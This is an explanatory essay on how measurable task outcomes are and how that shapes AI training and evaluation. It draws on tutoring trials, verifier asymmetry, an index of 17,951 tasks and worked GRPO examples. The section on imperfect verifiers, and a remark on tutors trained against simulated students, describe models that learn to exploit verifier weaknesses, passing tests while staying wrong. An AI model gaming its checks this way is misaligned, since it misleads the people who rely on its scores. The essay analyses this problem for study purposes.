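# How the measurability of outcomes limits the automation and evaluation of tasks

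## What does it mean to measure the outcome of a task?

An outcome is measurable to the extent that people can find out whether the work achieved what they wanted. A programmer can run a new sorting function against a set of tests and learn within a second whether it passes. By contrast, a school that adopts a new way of teaching fractions may wait years to learn whether its pupils got better at mathematics, and the teachers may still disagree about how much of the change came from the new method. Measurability matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because developers train AI systems by scoring their attempts, and buyers and regulators judge finished systems partly by their scores.

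### Output and outcome

People who evaluate aid projects and government programs have worked with this problem for decades, and their terms are useful here. INTRAC's *Outputs, Outcomes and Impact* (2015), a guide to monitoring and evaluation, calls digging a well an activity and the finished well an output. Global Affairs Canada's *Results-Based Management tip sheet 3.2* defines an outcome as a change that derives from a project's outputs, and divides outcomes into immediate, intermediate and ultimate ones. For the well, the outcome might be that families drink cleaner water and fall ill less often. Whoever digs the well controls the output almost entirely but the outcome only in part. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, notes that governments' results also depend on outside factors.

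The same distinction applies to AI systems. The output is the document, code or decision that the system produces, and the outcome is what that output causes. For example, an AI system might read a student's answers to a practice exam and write a plan for one hour of tutoring, with the concepts to cover, the minutes to spend on each and the practice problems to set. The plan is the output, and the outcome is what the student can do on her own after the tutoring that she couldn't do before.

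*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), a study funded by Handshake AI, measured both the output and the outcome of AI tutoring for the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school. To judge the output, 51 experienced tutors compared pairs of AI-written plans, with the systems' names hidden, on eight criteria such as the relevance of the concepts, the division of time and the accuracy of the answer keys. To measure the outcome, students took a test, received an hour of tutoring from an AI system or a human, and then took a second test with new questions and no help. The outcome measure was the second score minus the first. The analysis covered 2,383 students, including a comparison group that received no tutoring.

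The ratings of the plans only partly matched how much students learned. The reviewers liked the plans of Anthropic's Opus models best, and one of those models, Opus 4.8 at an extra-high reasoning setting, also produced the largest average gain, 16.0 percentage points. But Opus 5, the reference point for the statistical tests on the plan ranking, came tenth of twelve AI tutors on learning, at 12.6 points. The two models' uncertainty ranges overlap, so the exact order means little, and the plan was only one part of an hour that also included conversation and practice. Still, Northcutt and colleagues say explicitly that their plan ratings do not reflect how much students learned.

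The gain between the two tests overstates the effect of the tutoring, because students in the comparison group, who watched videos unrelated to the exam, gained 7.8 points without it. Only the difference between the groups' gains, about 6 points for the AI tutors taken together, can be attributed to the tutoring. The researchers therefore needed a group of students who received no tutoring to measure the outcome, while judging the plans took only the plans, the students' first tests and some experts.

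### Verifiers, false passes and proxy measures

A verifier is any procedure for judging whether a proposed result is good, or how good it is. The panel of tutors was a verifier for plans, and the second test was one for learning. An automatic score is one that a program computes without anyone exercising judgment at the time of scoring. For example, a program can score a multiple-choice answer by comparing it with an answer key.

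An automatic score can still be wrong. In *StudentBench*, the AI tutors wrote the answer keys to their own practice problems, and students who worked with one small model, GPT-5.4 mini, disputed the marked answer on about 11% of the quantitative problems they answered. Nobody confirmed that the disputed answers were wrong, but wherever a key was wrong, the program would have accepted a wrong answer that matched it. A bad result that the verifier accepts is a false pass. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes false passes in AI training, along with the reverse error, in which the verifier rejects a correct answer.

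One of the two errors is often more likely than the other, because many easy checks only test a condition that every good result must meet. A program that crashes on a simple valid input is certainly faulty, but one that handles ten test inputs may fail on the eleventh. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which covers training on such checks, therefore treats a failure as much more reliable evidence than a pass.

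Often the verifier examines a proxy measure, something measurable that stands in for the outcome people care about. Practice scores are a proxy for learning, but they can make a tool look successful even when students learn less with it. In a trial with 839 Turkish high-school students, some practiced mathematics with unrestricted access to GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, some with a version that withheld direct answers, and some with no AI. One of the researchers told PsyPost, in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, that students with unrestricted access scored 48% higher on practice problems than the group without AI, but after losing access they scored 17% lower on exams. Students with the answer-withholding version did about as well on the exam as the group without AI.

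Access to AI does not always reduce learning. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) includes a survey of such trials, including one in which unrestricted AI tutoring raised scores on an unassisted exam by 0.34 standard deviations. In another, AI help raised scores on the exercise itself but did not change learning. A rise in practice scores is therefore weak evidence of learning, since these scores rose both when students learned no more than the control group and when they learned less.

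Some proxies stand much closer to the outcome than others. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, sorted 88 studies of AI tutors by the strongest claim about learners that each could support:

| What the study established | Studies reaching at least this level |
|---|---|
| Quality of individual replies or components | 88 |
| Quality of the teaching | 76 |
| An effect on the task or the interaction | 27 |
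| Learning gains in real students | 10 |
| Learning that lasted or carried over to new material | 1 |

Not all of these studies set out to demonstrate learning, so the table is not a list of failures. The drop is probably partly because each step toward the outcome takes more time and more students. Northcutt and colleagues stopped at a test taken right after the tutoring because, they say, a long follow-up of a large sample would cost more, and newer models might overtake the ones under study before the results came out. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, by the LearnLM Team at Google and the education company Eedi (2025), looked slightly further ahead in a trial with 165 British students. Students solved new problems on subsequent topics 66.2% of the time after help from an AI tutor under expert supervision, compared with 60.7% after help from human tutors alone.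 This measure is closer to what a parent wants to know than a rating of the tutor's messages, but it is still some way from showing what the student will remember in a year.

### Solving and checking

Checking a result takes far less work than producing it for some tasks, and far more for others. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay by the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025), illustrates this range with everyday examples.

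The outcome of a Sudoku puzzle is easy to measure. The solver must fill a grid so that every row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once, and usually has to try many candidates and abandon most of them. Someone checking a finished grid only has to read its nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes.

Adding two 900-digit numbers takes nearly as much work to check as to do. The solver works through 900 columns, carrying digits from one to the next, and a checker who wants to be certain has to do much the same. Shortcuts, such as comparing the remainders the numbers leave after division by nine, catch only some errors. For example, a sum with two digits swapped leaves the same remainder as the correct one, so it passes the check.

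A novel diet is at the hard end of the scale. Wei's example, "Eat only bison and broccoli", takes seconds to propose, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years, since researchers would have to recruit people, keep them on the diet and compare their health with that of people who ate something else. A doctor's treatment recommendation also often takes much longer to evaluate than to make, as does the tutoring plan if the aim is lasting knowledge.

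Part of the reason is that output and outcome can differ. With Sudoku and addition, a correct grid or sum is all that anyone wanted, so checking the output also checks the outcome. With the diet, everything of value happens after the output exists. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) relates the asymmetry to P versus NP, the open question in computer science of whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. The analogy fits Sudoku well but not the diet, where the obstacle is waiting for human bodies to respond, which no amount of computation can remove.

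### How preparation changes the cost of checking

The effort of checking an answer also depends on what the checker has at hand. With the correct sum of the two 900-digit numbers written down, the checker only has to compare digits. Wei makes this point about competition mathematics, where an answer key makes any final answer trivial to check, and about programming, where reading someone's code for errors is tedious but running it against a thorough set of tests is quick. LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, works this way. Somebody has to write the key or the tests, but only once, and every later attempt is easy to check. A list of famous Dutch soccer players helps only partly in checking answers to a request to name a Dutch soccer player, because an obscure name still needs looking up.

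An answer key also requires that someone already know the answer. The blog post *Rethinking verifiability* separates problems that come with their own check, such as a coding task with self-contained tests, from problems that can be checked only with privileged information, such as a reference solution. In mathematics, proof assistants remove the need for a key. These programs, the best known of which is Lean, check every step of a proof written in a formal language, even if nobody has proved the statement before.

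The tutoring study also needed preparation. Former GRE question writers wrote two matched tests of 27 questions each. The questions were new because old ones might have been in the models' training data. Once the tests were written, scoring a student's progress over the hour took no expert judgment. However, the tests did not measure whether the student would still know the material the following spring.

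Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, offers a mathematical way to separate what preparation can fix from what it cannot. Let *X* be the request a model receives and *Y* the target output. *H(Y)* measures the uncertainty about *Y* before anyone reads the request, and *I(X;Y)* measures how much of that uncertainty the request removes. The ratio *R\** = *I(X;Y)* / *H(Y)* is the task's reliability ceiling, and the shortfall has two parts:

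1 − *R\** = δ<sub>r</sub> + δ<sub>u</sub>

The term δ<sub>r</sub> covers information that exists but is missing from the request, and δ<sub>u</sub> covers matters of taste or judgment, where there is no fact to supply. In arithmetic both are zero. In medical diagnosis, according to Majumdar, only δ<sub>r</sub> is positive, and more tests on the patient can shrink it. Creative writing has a positive δ<sub>u</sub>, which added context can't remove. The scheme covers whether a determinate right answer exists, but not how hard it is to find. For example, whether bison and broccoli improve people's health on some agreed measure is a question of fact, but answering it would take years.

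### Why training and evaluation need a score

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts at a task and adjusting the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For example, a model might make eight attempts at a mathematics problem whose answer is 17. A program compares each final answer with the key and awards 1 or 0, and the training procedure adjusts the model to favor the attempts that earned a 1. A training score that comes from an automatic check like this, rather than from anyone's opinion, is called a verifiable reward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions and games as fields where such checks are available. People or other models can also supply scores, but without any scores the procedure would have no basis for favoring one attempt over another. Wei argues from this that the more checkable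 a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, so people can use it to compare different systems on the same work. According to *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025), developers and regulators use such evaluations to decide whether a system is safe to deploy, and companies use them to decide whether it can take over particular tasks. A benchmark needs a verifier, just as training does, and an automatic one makes the comparison much easier to repeat for every new model. Good practice is still unsettled, even with automatic verifiers. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US standards agency NIST invited comments on a draft guide until March 2026 and described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

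The lack of a usable score can therefore limit automation in two ways. Developers may find it hard to train a system to do the task well, and the people who would rely on its work may find it hard to judge whether to trust it. Adak and colleagues raise both problems for AI tutors, asking whether anyone can tell if a tutor helps students learn and whether anyone can train it to teach better.

An outcome measure can be good enough for evaluating a tutor but too slow for training one. *StudentBench* gives a school reasonable grounds for judging an AI tutor's short-term effect, but the study took two months to yield 2,139 usable AI tutoring sessions. Conversely, Adak and colleagues describe tutors whose training score comes partly from a simulated student, a model that predicts whether a learner would get the next question right. Developers can generate that score whenever they like, but the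 tutor may learn tricks that work only on the simulation, so a high score gives a school little reason for confidence in the tutor.

Having a second model check the first one's work does not automatically make that work trustworthy. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) gives the example of translation, which is about as hard to check as to do, because a reader who wants to be sure of a paragraph has to translate it herself. A model that checks another model's translation faces nearly the same task, and it is unclear how much its approval adds to the reader's confidence.

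## Which tasks have outcomes that can be measured objectively?

Some outcomes are easier to measure than others. A payroll clerk and a psychotherapist both do work that someone can check, but the clerk can find out the same day whether payments match employees' contracts, while the therapist may never find out how much a particular session helped. Listing the properties that make a result checkable helps in comparing such different tasks.

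### Five properties of an easy check

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, Wei breaks checkability down into five properties:

1. Everyone agrees on what counts as a good solution.
2. Someone can check a solution within seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. The verdict closely follows the real quality of the solution, which Wei calls low noise.
5. The check ranks solutions from better to worse, instead of only passing or failing them.

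One of Wei's examples, finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of a fixed size, has all five properties. A program can instantly test whether the eleven fit without overlapping, and a smaller outer hexagon is always better than a larger one. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes and tests many candidate solutions, has improved on earlier answers to problems of this kind. The fifth property is probably the least essential. Wei notes that most AI benchmarks score each answer only as right or wrong, and that averaging over many questions still produces a graded score.

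The table rates eight tasks on the five properties. The ratings are rough judgments of the outcome people want, not just of the document handed over.

| Task | Agreed standard | Fast | Scalable | Low noise | Gradable by degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing hexagons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Formal proof | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Payroll run | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
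| Forecast of tomorrow's rain | Yes | No, a day | Yes | Only over many days | Yes |
| Factual essay | Mostly | No, hours | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Legal brief | Partly | No, months | No | No | Partly |
| Psychotherapy | Partly | No, months or years | No | No | Roughly |
| Corporate strategy | No | No, years | No | No | Roughly |

Payroll can be checked almost completely. A program can recompute every payment from the recorded hours, but it won't catch a wrong payment if someone entered the wrong hours. Rain forecasts are slow to check, but checking them takes very little effort, since a weather service can score thousands every morning. If a forecast gives a 70% chance of rain, one dry day is little evidence of its quality, but over a few hundred such forecasts it should rain about 70% of the time.

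Only some aspects of a legal brief can be measured objectively. A paralegal can quickly confirm that every case it cites exists. It is harder to tell whether the brief helped the client, because the ruling may come months later and the judge might have ruled the same way after reading a worse brief.

### Why some outcomes resist measurement

People may disagree about what counts as a good result. Suppose a city redesigns its main square, and afterwards shop sales fall by 5% while twice as many people sit outside. The shopkeepers may call the redesign a failure and the residents a success, even though both accept the numbers. More data wouldn't settle the disagreement, because the two groups want different things from the square.

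Other results arrive too late to be of much use. A career adviser who steers a 17-year-old toward nursing might need 20 years to find out how that career turned out, and by then the job market will have changed.

Observing a result can also be expensive, destructive or dangerous. An engineer could learn exactly how much weight a floor can bear by loading it until it collapsed, but the floor would then have to be replaced. Testing an evacuation plan in a real fire would put people in danger.

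A result that everyone can see may still have several causes. If a job center coaches 100 unemployed people and 60 of them find work, some would have found it anyway, and a new warehouse nearby may have hired others. *StudentBench* dealt with this problem by including a group of students who received no tutoring. But a company choosing a strategy can't follow two at once and compare the profits.

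A quick and accurate check can also cover only part of the result. Wei writes that any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram works properly, although building one takes a team of engineers many years. A layperson can see whether the photos load, but not whether the site stores passwords safely or could handle a million visitors at once.

Wei's low-noise property covers both outside causes and partial measures, but they need different remedies. The effects of outside causes tend to cancel out over many cases, provided they vary at random. A job center that decided by lottery whom to coach, and followed thousands of people, could estimate the effect of coaching fairly well. More cases don't fix a partial measure, so someone who checked a thousand websites by clicking through them would still miss the password problem on each one.

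### Observing the work instead of the result

Managers who can't observe a result can sometimes still observe the work. The political scientist James Q. Wilson (1989), in *Bureaucracy*, sorted government agencies by whether managers can see their outputs and their outcomes. By outputs, Wilson means what the staff do from day to day, which is broader than the finished document or decision. The two questions give four types of agency:

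| | Managers can observe outcomes | Managers cannot observe outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| **Managers can observe the work** | Production agency, such as a tax authority | Procedural agency, such as an army in peacetime |
| **Managers cannot observe the work** | Craft agency, such as an army at war | Coping agency, such as a school or a police patrol |

A tax authority can see both how many returns its auditors examine and how much money comes in. A peacetime army can watch its soldiers train, but it can't find out whether they would win a war. Once a war starts, commanders lose sight of much of what their soldiers do, but they can see which side holds a town. Policing is the hardest of the four to measure, because officers work out of their chief's sight and nobody knows how many crimes their presence prevented.

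AI may make work easier to observe without making its outcomes easier to observe. A police sergeant can't hear what an officer says to a couple arguing at home, but software can save every message that an AI counselor sends. In Wilson's terms, counseling would move from coping to procedural, because a supervisor could check whether the counselor followed an approved method but would still not know whether the client got better.

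### An index of 17,951 tasks

Several groups of researchers have tried to rate all the tasks in an economy for how well they suit AI. Most start from O\*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that lists the tasks in each occupation. *What Can Machines Learn, and What Does It Mean for Occupations* (Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock, 2018) rated 18,156 of these tasks for their "suitability for machine learning", scoring each on 23 criteria (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *Suitability for Machine Learning Rubric*). It found that most occupations included some suitable tasks, but that machine learning could take over few occupations completely. Firms would usually have to redesign jobs to benefit.

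*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) addresses the narrower question of how feasible it is to build a software environment in which a language model could learn a given task by reinforcement learning (RL). Its RL Feasibility Index covers 17,951 O\*NET tasks in 894 occupations. A language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash in the latest version, reads each task together with the job title. The title matters because a statistical assistant who "prepares reports" formats tables of numbers, while a chief sustainability officer doing so weighs qualitative evidence and other people's views.

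The model first classifies each task by whether it requires a physical body. This step is called the physical feasibility gate, and 43.9% of the scored tasks fail it and receive a 0. For every other task, the model predicts the main obstacle to training and then scores eight dimensions from 1 to 10, writing a short justification before each score.

| Dimension | Meaning of a 1 | Meaning of a 10 |
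|---|---|---|
| Verification method | Only rare experts can judge, they disagree, and there is nothing to inspect | A program can check the result with certainty |
| Environment simulability | The task needs live markets or real people with something at stake | The setting is digital and very cheap to copy |
| State observability | Critical information is unwritten or bodily | All the information is available digitally |
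| Task variability | Every case is unique | Every case has the same structure |
| Sequential decision depth | Dozens of decisions depend on one another | One step is enough |
| Feedback density | Feedback is rare, late and general | Feedback is immediate and covers each step |
| Tool accessibility | The work runs through complex proprietary screens | The work is text, code or direct commands to software |
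| Output tangibility | The quality lies in an ongoing process or relationship | The result is a self-contained product |

If *S̄* is the mean of the eight scores, the task's index is:

Index = (*S̄* − 1) / 9 × 100

A task rated 1 on every dimension scores 0, one rated 10 on every dimension scores 100, and one with a mean rating of 5.5 scores 50. An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores, with more weight on the tasks that O\*NET rates as important.

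Clerical jobs score highest. In the first version of the paper, which used the older Gemini 2.5 Flash as the scorer, data entry keyers led with 71.0, followed by correspondence clerks and proofreaders at 68.6 each. Credit authorizers and payroll clerks were also in the top five. Dishwashers, stonemasons, paperhangers and pile driver operators were among those that scored 0, because all their tasks failed the gate. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the scorer, 47 occupations score 0, and data entry keyers, proofreaders and payroll clerks are still near the top.

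Tasks such as washing dishes and stonemasonry score 0 because the index covers only training in software and leaves out robots. Their outcomes are easy to check, since anyone can see whether a plate is clean and a spirit level will show whether a wall is straight. A low score can therefore mean either that the outcome is hard to check or that the work is physical, and only the scores on the separate dimensions show which.

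Older exposure measures mostly estimate which tasks AI can already help with. The most widely cited one, by Eloundou and colleagues (2024), scores a task 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes without loss of quality, 0.5 if that would require additional software, and 0 otherwise. Across all occupations, this measure correlates with the RL Feasibility Index at 0.91, largely because both give physical work low scores. Among the tasks that pass the gate, the correlation falls to 0.38.

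Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink split the occupations at the median of each measure to find where the two disagree. Forty-eight occupations, including nuclear reactor operators and railroad conductors, score high on the RL index and low on the older measure. Their work involves little text, but instruments often show promptly whether they did it correctly. Another 48, including microbiologists, show the reverse. This second group accounted for about 5% of the US positions in the researchers' data for October 2022. About 44% of the group's positions were at manager level or above, compared with 18% of all positions. This fits the idea that language models can help managers write and summarize, while the results of management remain hard to score.

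### One factor among eight, or a bottleneck?

Because the index is an average of eight dimensions, verification can change a task's score by at most 12.5 points out of 100, the same as the convenience of the software interface. A task that scored 1 on verification and 10 on the other seven dimensions would have an index of 87.5, well above the average for data entry keyers.

The scoring guide rules out this exact example, because a 1 on verification implies that there is nothing to inspect, while a 10 on output tangibility requires a finished product. But a milder version could easily occur. A task with a 2 on verification and an 8 on everything else would get 69.4, slightly more than the average for proofreaders, whose work is mostly easy to check.

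Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink defend equal weights by arguing that a perfectly verifiable task that can't be simulated is no easier to train on than a perfectly simulable task that can't be verified. This is a good reason to treat the two dimensions alike, but not to average them, because if either defect is enough to prevent training, a high score on one dimension can't make up for a low score on the other. They already accept this reasoning for physical tasks, which they score 0 because favorable scores elsewhere wouldn't make training in software feasible. They also average simulability with the other dimensions even though they call it a prerequisite.

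One alternative is to use the lowest of the eight scores instead of the mean. The task with a 2 and seven 8s would then drop from 69.4 to 11.1, below a task with a 5 on everything, which would stay at 44.4. But this rule seems too strict for some dimensions. A clumsy interface or a long chain of decisions makes training harder and more expensive, but not impossible.

Verification is a matter of degree too, since people or other models can supply the training score where no program can. The scoring guide counts such methods, including ones that might plausibly become available within five years. A threshold is probably the best way to handle verification in the index. If no available score tracks the quality of the work at all, the index should be close to 0 regardless of the other dimensions. Above that threshold, better verification makes training gradually easier, so averaging it with the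 other dimensions is reasonable.

Averaging the eight scores may matter less in practice than the extreme example suggests, because they tend to rise and fall together. A single underlying factor accounts for 69% of their variation in the latest version. Feedback density and output tangibility also partly reflect whether anyone can check the result, so checkability has more than an eighth of the total weight. The main exception is tool accessibility, which is nearly unrelated to the other seven dimensions. A plain-text writing task, such as drafting a company's strategy, can score high on it even if the result is hard to judge. Averaging is therefore most likely to mislead for office work with contested results.

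### Scores supplied by language models

To test whether the choice of model matters, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink had GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3 score the same tasks. Scores from each pair of models had correlations of about 0.97 for occupations and between 0.87 and 0.90 for single tasks. Each pair gave the same result at the physical gate for about 94 to 95% of tasks. GLM-5.3 gave higher scores than the others, averaging 59.6 for tasks that passed the gate, compared with about 52.

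Much of this agreement comes from the gate. The reported averages imply that passing or failing it accounts for about four-fifths of the variation in Gemini's task scores. Two models that agreed completely about which tasks are physical, but not at all about how to score the rest, would still reach a correlation of roughly 0.8. The actual correlations are higher, so the models agree to some extent about digital work, but less than the overall correlations suggest.

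One of the paper's findings about pay also changed between versions. In the first version, after adjusting for seniority, an occupation that paid about 2.7 times as much as another scored almost 13 points higher. In the latest version, it scored 1.5 points lower, a difference well within the margin of error. Both figures use job data from October 2022. The most obvious explanation is the change of scoring model, though other details of the method may have changed too.

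Models can also agree with each other and be wrong, since they learn from similar text and may share misconceptions. Eloundou and colleagues had both GPT-4 and human annotators rate tasks under their scheme. Among digital tasks, the RL Feasibility Index has a correlation of 0.38 with GPT-4's ratings but −0.10 with the human ones. GPT-4 and the humans differed sharply on some jobs, such as medical transcriptionists, whose exposure GPT-4 rated at 0.87 and the humans at 0.23. The humans may have been wrong, but the index's agreement with the older measure on digital work seems to depend on both sets of scores coming from language models.

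Another reason for caution is that agreement among language models can show that they apply a scoring guide consistently, but not that the guide covers the right features. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) used language models to score about 19,000 O\*NET tasks on four features, such as how much digital data exists and how much unwritten know-how the task requires. None of the four is whether anyone can check the result. Scores from Schaal's reasoning models also correlated with one another above 0.8, and he takes this as evidence that the method is robust. However, his index and the RL Feasibility Index give different pictures of management, though both are meant to look beyond what AI can currently do. Schaal's index ranks management among the most exposed occupations, while executives had the lowest average of any seniority level in the first version of the RL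 Feasibility Index.

Other measures also disagree. In *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, Steele and Cruz (2026) found marked differences among six projections of AI exposure and averaged five models, including their own, to give career seekers a clearer signal. Averaging helps with errors that differ between models but not with errors they share, and many of these models rely on the same O\*NET task lists.

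These lists may leave out the parts of a job that are hardest to measure. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) points out that a list of tasks misses the work that connects them. *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O\*NET System* (Putka, Voss and Lewis, 2026) reviews 19 studies and warns that a narrow focus on tasks may overstate AI's effect on occupations, partly because it ignores how workers adapt to change. For example, a task database is unlikely to include noticing that a fellow nurse is overwhelmed and taking over one of her patients, even though a nurse who does this is doing her job well.

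Other researchers have tried to tie the models' scores to outside evidence. *The Delegation Divide* (2026), an index of which tasks people could delegate to AI agents, checks its scores against blind human ratings. In *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026), the scoring model receives retrieved evidence and O\*NET survey answers about, for example, how important it is to be exact. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) adjusts the models' ratings using records of how people use AI, although by its own account one of its weights "is not an empirical quantity". For the RL Feasibility Index, the most direct test would be to build training environments for a sample of high-scoring and low-scoring digital tasks and see which ones models learn more easily.

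## Why is a task easier to train for when its outcome can be checked automatically?

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, and an automatic check can provide those scores quickly and cheaply. Wei and another AI researcher, Andrej Karpathy, have used this observation to make general claims about which tasks AI will learn to do.

### Verifier's law and Karpathy's conditions

Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* that tasks are easier to train for when they are easier to check, a claim he calls "verifier's law". His reason is that networks learn most when developers can make many adjustments and each one carries a lot of information. If a check takes one second, a single computer can score 86,400 attempts in a day, while a trial of a bison and broccoli diet would produce one result after several years. Wei expects AI to solve every task that is both solvable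 and easy to verify. He describes ease of training as proportional to verifiability, but verifiability has no agreed unit, so the law is best read as a tendency.

Karpathy, in *Verifiability*, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing two ways of making software. Programmers write traditional software by hand, so it can only automate what someone can specify as exact rules. Karpathy thinks that in the 1980s the best predictor of which jobs computers would change was whether the work followed such rules, as bookkeeping and typing did. With neural networks, developers instead specify an objective and let the training procedure search for a network that meets it. For example, nobody can write exact rules for recognizing a cat in a photo, but anyone with labeled photos can score how often a network gets it right. Karpathy therefore thinks the best predictor is now whether someone can verify the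 work.

He describes this in terms of how much an AI system can practice, and sets three conditions for the practice environment. It must be resettable (the system can start a new attempt), efficient (it can make many attempts) and rewardable (an automatic process can score each attempt). Chess meets all three, since a program can set up the board again, play thousands of games and determine the winner from the rules. Negotiating a divorce settlement meets none of them, because the lawyer can't restart the talks to try a different opening offer, the talks take months, and no program can score the agreement.

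A task is resettable if it can be attempted again from the same starting point. This condition adds the most to Wei's five properties because it concerns the task itself rather than the check on its outcome. A surgeon can see whether the bleeding has stopped, but she can't repeat the operation on the same patient from the first incision. A good simulator might solve this problem, but its usefulness for training would depend on how closely it resembles a patient.

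### One step of training

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for a mathematics model, shows how a check turns into learning. In the earlier example of eight attempts at a mathematics problem, suppose that two are right, so they earn a reward of 1 and the other six earn 0. The procedure then compares each attempt with the rest of its group, using a formula that *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sets out:

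Advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each passing attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failing attempt gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. The procedure makes the words in the passing attempts more likely and the words in the failing attempts less likely, in proportion to these numbers. It also limits how much the model can change in one step, so that one lucky group doesn't have too much influence.

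Every word in an attempt gets the same advantage. If a passing attempt contains an unnecessary step, the procedure reinforces it along with the useful steps. This matters less over many groups, because useful steps appear more often in passing attempts than in failing ones.

The advantages depend on how many attempts in the group succeed:

| Passes out of 8 | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
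|---|---|---|
| 0 | None to score | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | None to score |

When all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the rewards. A problem is therefore useful for training only if the model solves it on some attempts but not others. When the rewards are all equal, the standard deviation is also 0, so programmers add a small constant to the formula to avoid dividing by zero, as *OR Else* (2026) describes.

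Dividing by the standard deviation is debatable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that it gives extra weight to problems on which nearly all attempts have the same result, and reports a proposal to drop it. But without the division, a single success among many failures would count for less, and such a success may be what the model most needs to learn from.

In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues applied GRPO on a large scale. They started from a base model, one trained only to predict text, and rewarded it for correct final answers and for following a simple format, without showing it examples of good reasoning. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are all numbers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's. The model also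 began to write longer answers and to go back over its own steps. Guo and colleagues conclude that such gains depend mainly on hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power, rather than on large amounts of human annotation.

### When the verifier makes mistakes

Many real verifiers make mistakes, unlike the one in this account. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at a programming task and 50 are right. The verifier accepts all 50, but it also accepts 95 (10%) of the 950 wrong ones. Training then rewards 145 attempts, of which only about 34% are right.

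The harm from false passes depends on what they have in common. If the verifier's mistakes are random, a right attempt still earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0.1 on average. The average over all attempts is 0.145, so right attempts score above it and wrong ones score below it on average. The model should therefore still improve, but more slowly.

The problem is much worse if the false passes share a trick. For example, all 95 bad programs might skip a case that the tests never try. Each would earn the same full reward as a correct program, so training would make both kinds more common. If both kinds grew at the same rate, the model's programs would eventually pass every time but be wrong about two-thirds of the time. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) warn in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that models trained with imperfect verifiers may learn to exploit the verifier's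 weaknesses instead of solving the task.

Verifiers also reject right answers. According to Cai and colleagues, this is especially common in mathematics, where a rigid program may mark "1/2" wrong because the answer key has "0.5". They tried having a small language model re-examine the answers the program rejected. Rejecting right answers usually does less damage than accepting wrong ones. If a verifier rejected half of the 50 right attempts and all of the wrong ones, the model would learn from only 25 successes, but all 25 would be right.

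### Searching for a good answer at the time of use

A verifier can also help after training. A user can ask a model for many attempts at the same problem and keep one that the verifier accepts. If each attempt has a 5% chance of being right, the chance that 50 attempts are all wrong is 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 8%. A perfect verifier would therefore find a right answer among the 50 about 92% of the time.

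The faulty verifier gives a very different result. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the chance of ending up with a right answer when the user picks at random among the accepted attempts:

*S<sub>N</sub>* = (*a* / *s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>*N*</sup>)

Here *N* is the number of attempts, *a* is the chance that an attempt is both right and accepted, and *s* is the chance that an attempt is accepted, whether right or wrong. With the numbers above, *a* is 0.05 and *s* is 0.145. The first factor, *a* / *s*, is the 34% from before and does not depend on *N*. The second factor is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one attempt, and it approaches 1 as *N* increases.

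| Attempts | Success with a perfect verifier | Success with the faulty verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 19% |
| 10 | 40% | 27% |
| 20 | 64% | 33% |
| 50 | 92% | 34% |
| 100 | 99% | 34% |

With few attempts, the two verifiers perform similarly because most of the difficulty is in producing a right answer at all. After about 20 attempts, further attempts bring almost no improvement with the faulty verifier.

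These figures assume that every problem is equally hard, which makes repeated attempts look more effective than they are. Iyengar reports that a small Llama model solved problems from a mathematics benchmark on an average of 27% of its attempts. If the problems were equally hard, the model would solve 96% of them within ten attempts, but it solved only 61% because it almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. With up to 10,000 attempts per problem, the model found the right answer at least once for 98% of the problems, but its most common answer was right only about 43% of the time.

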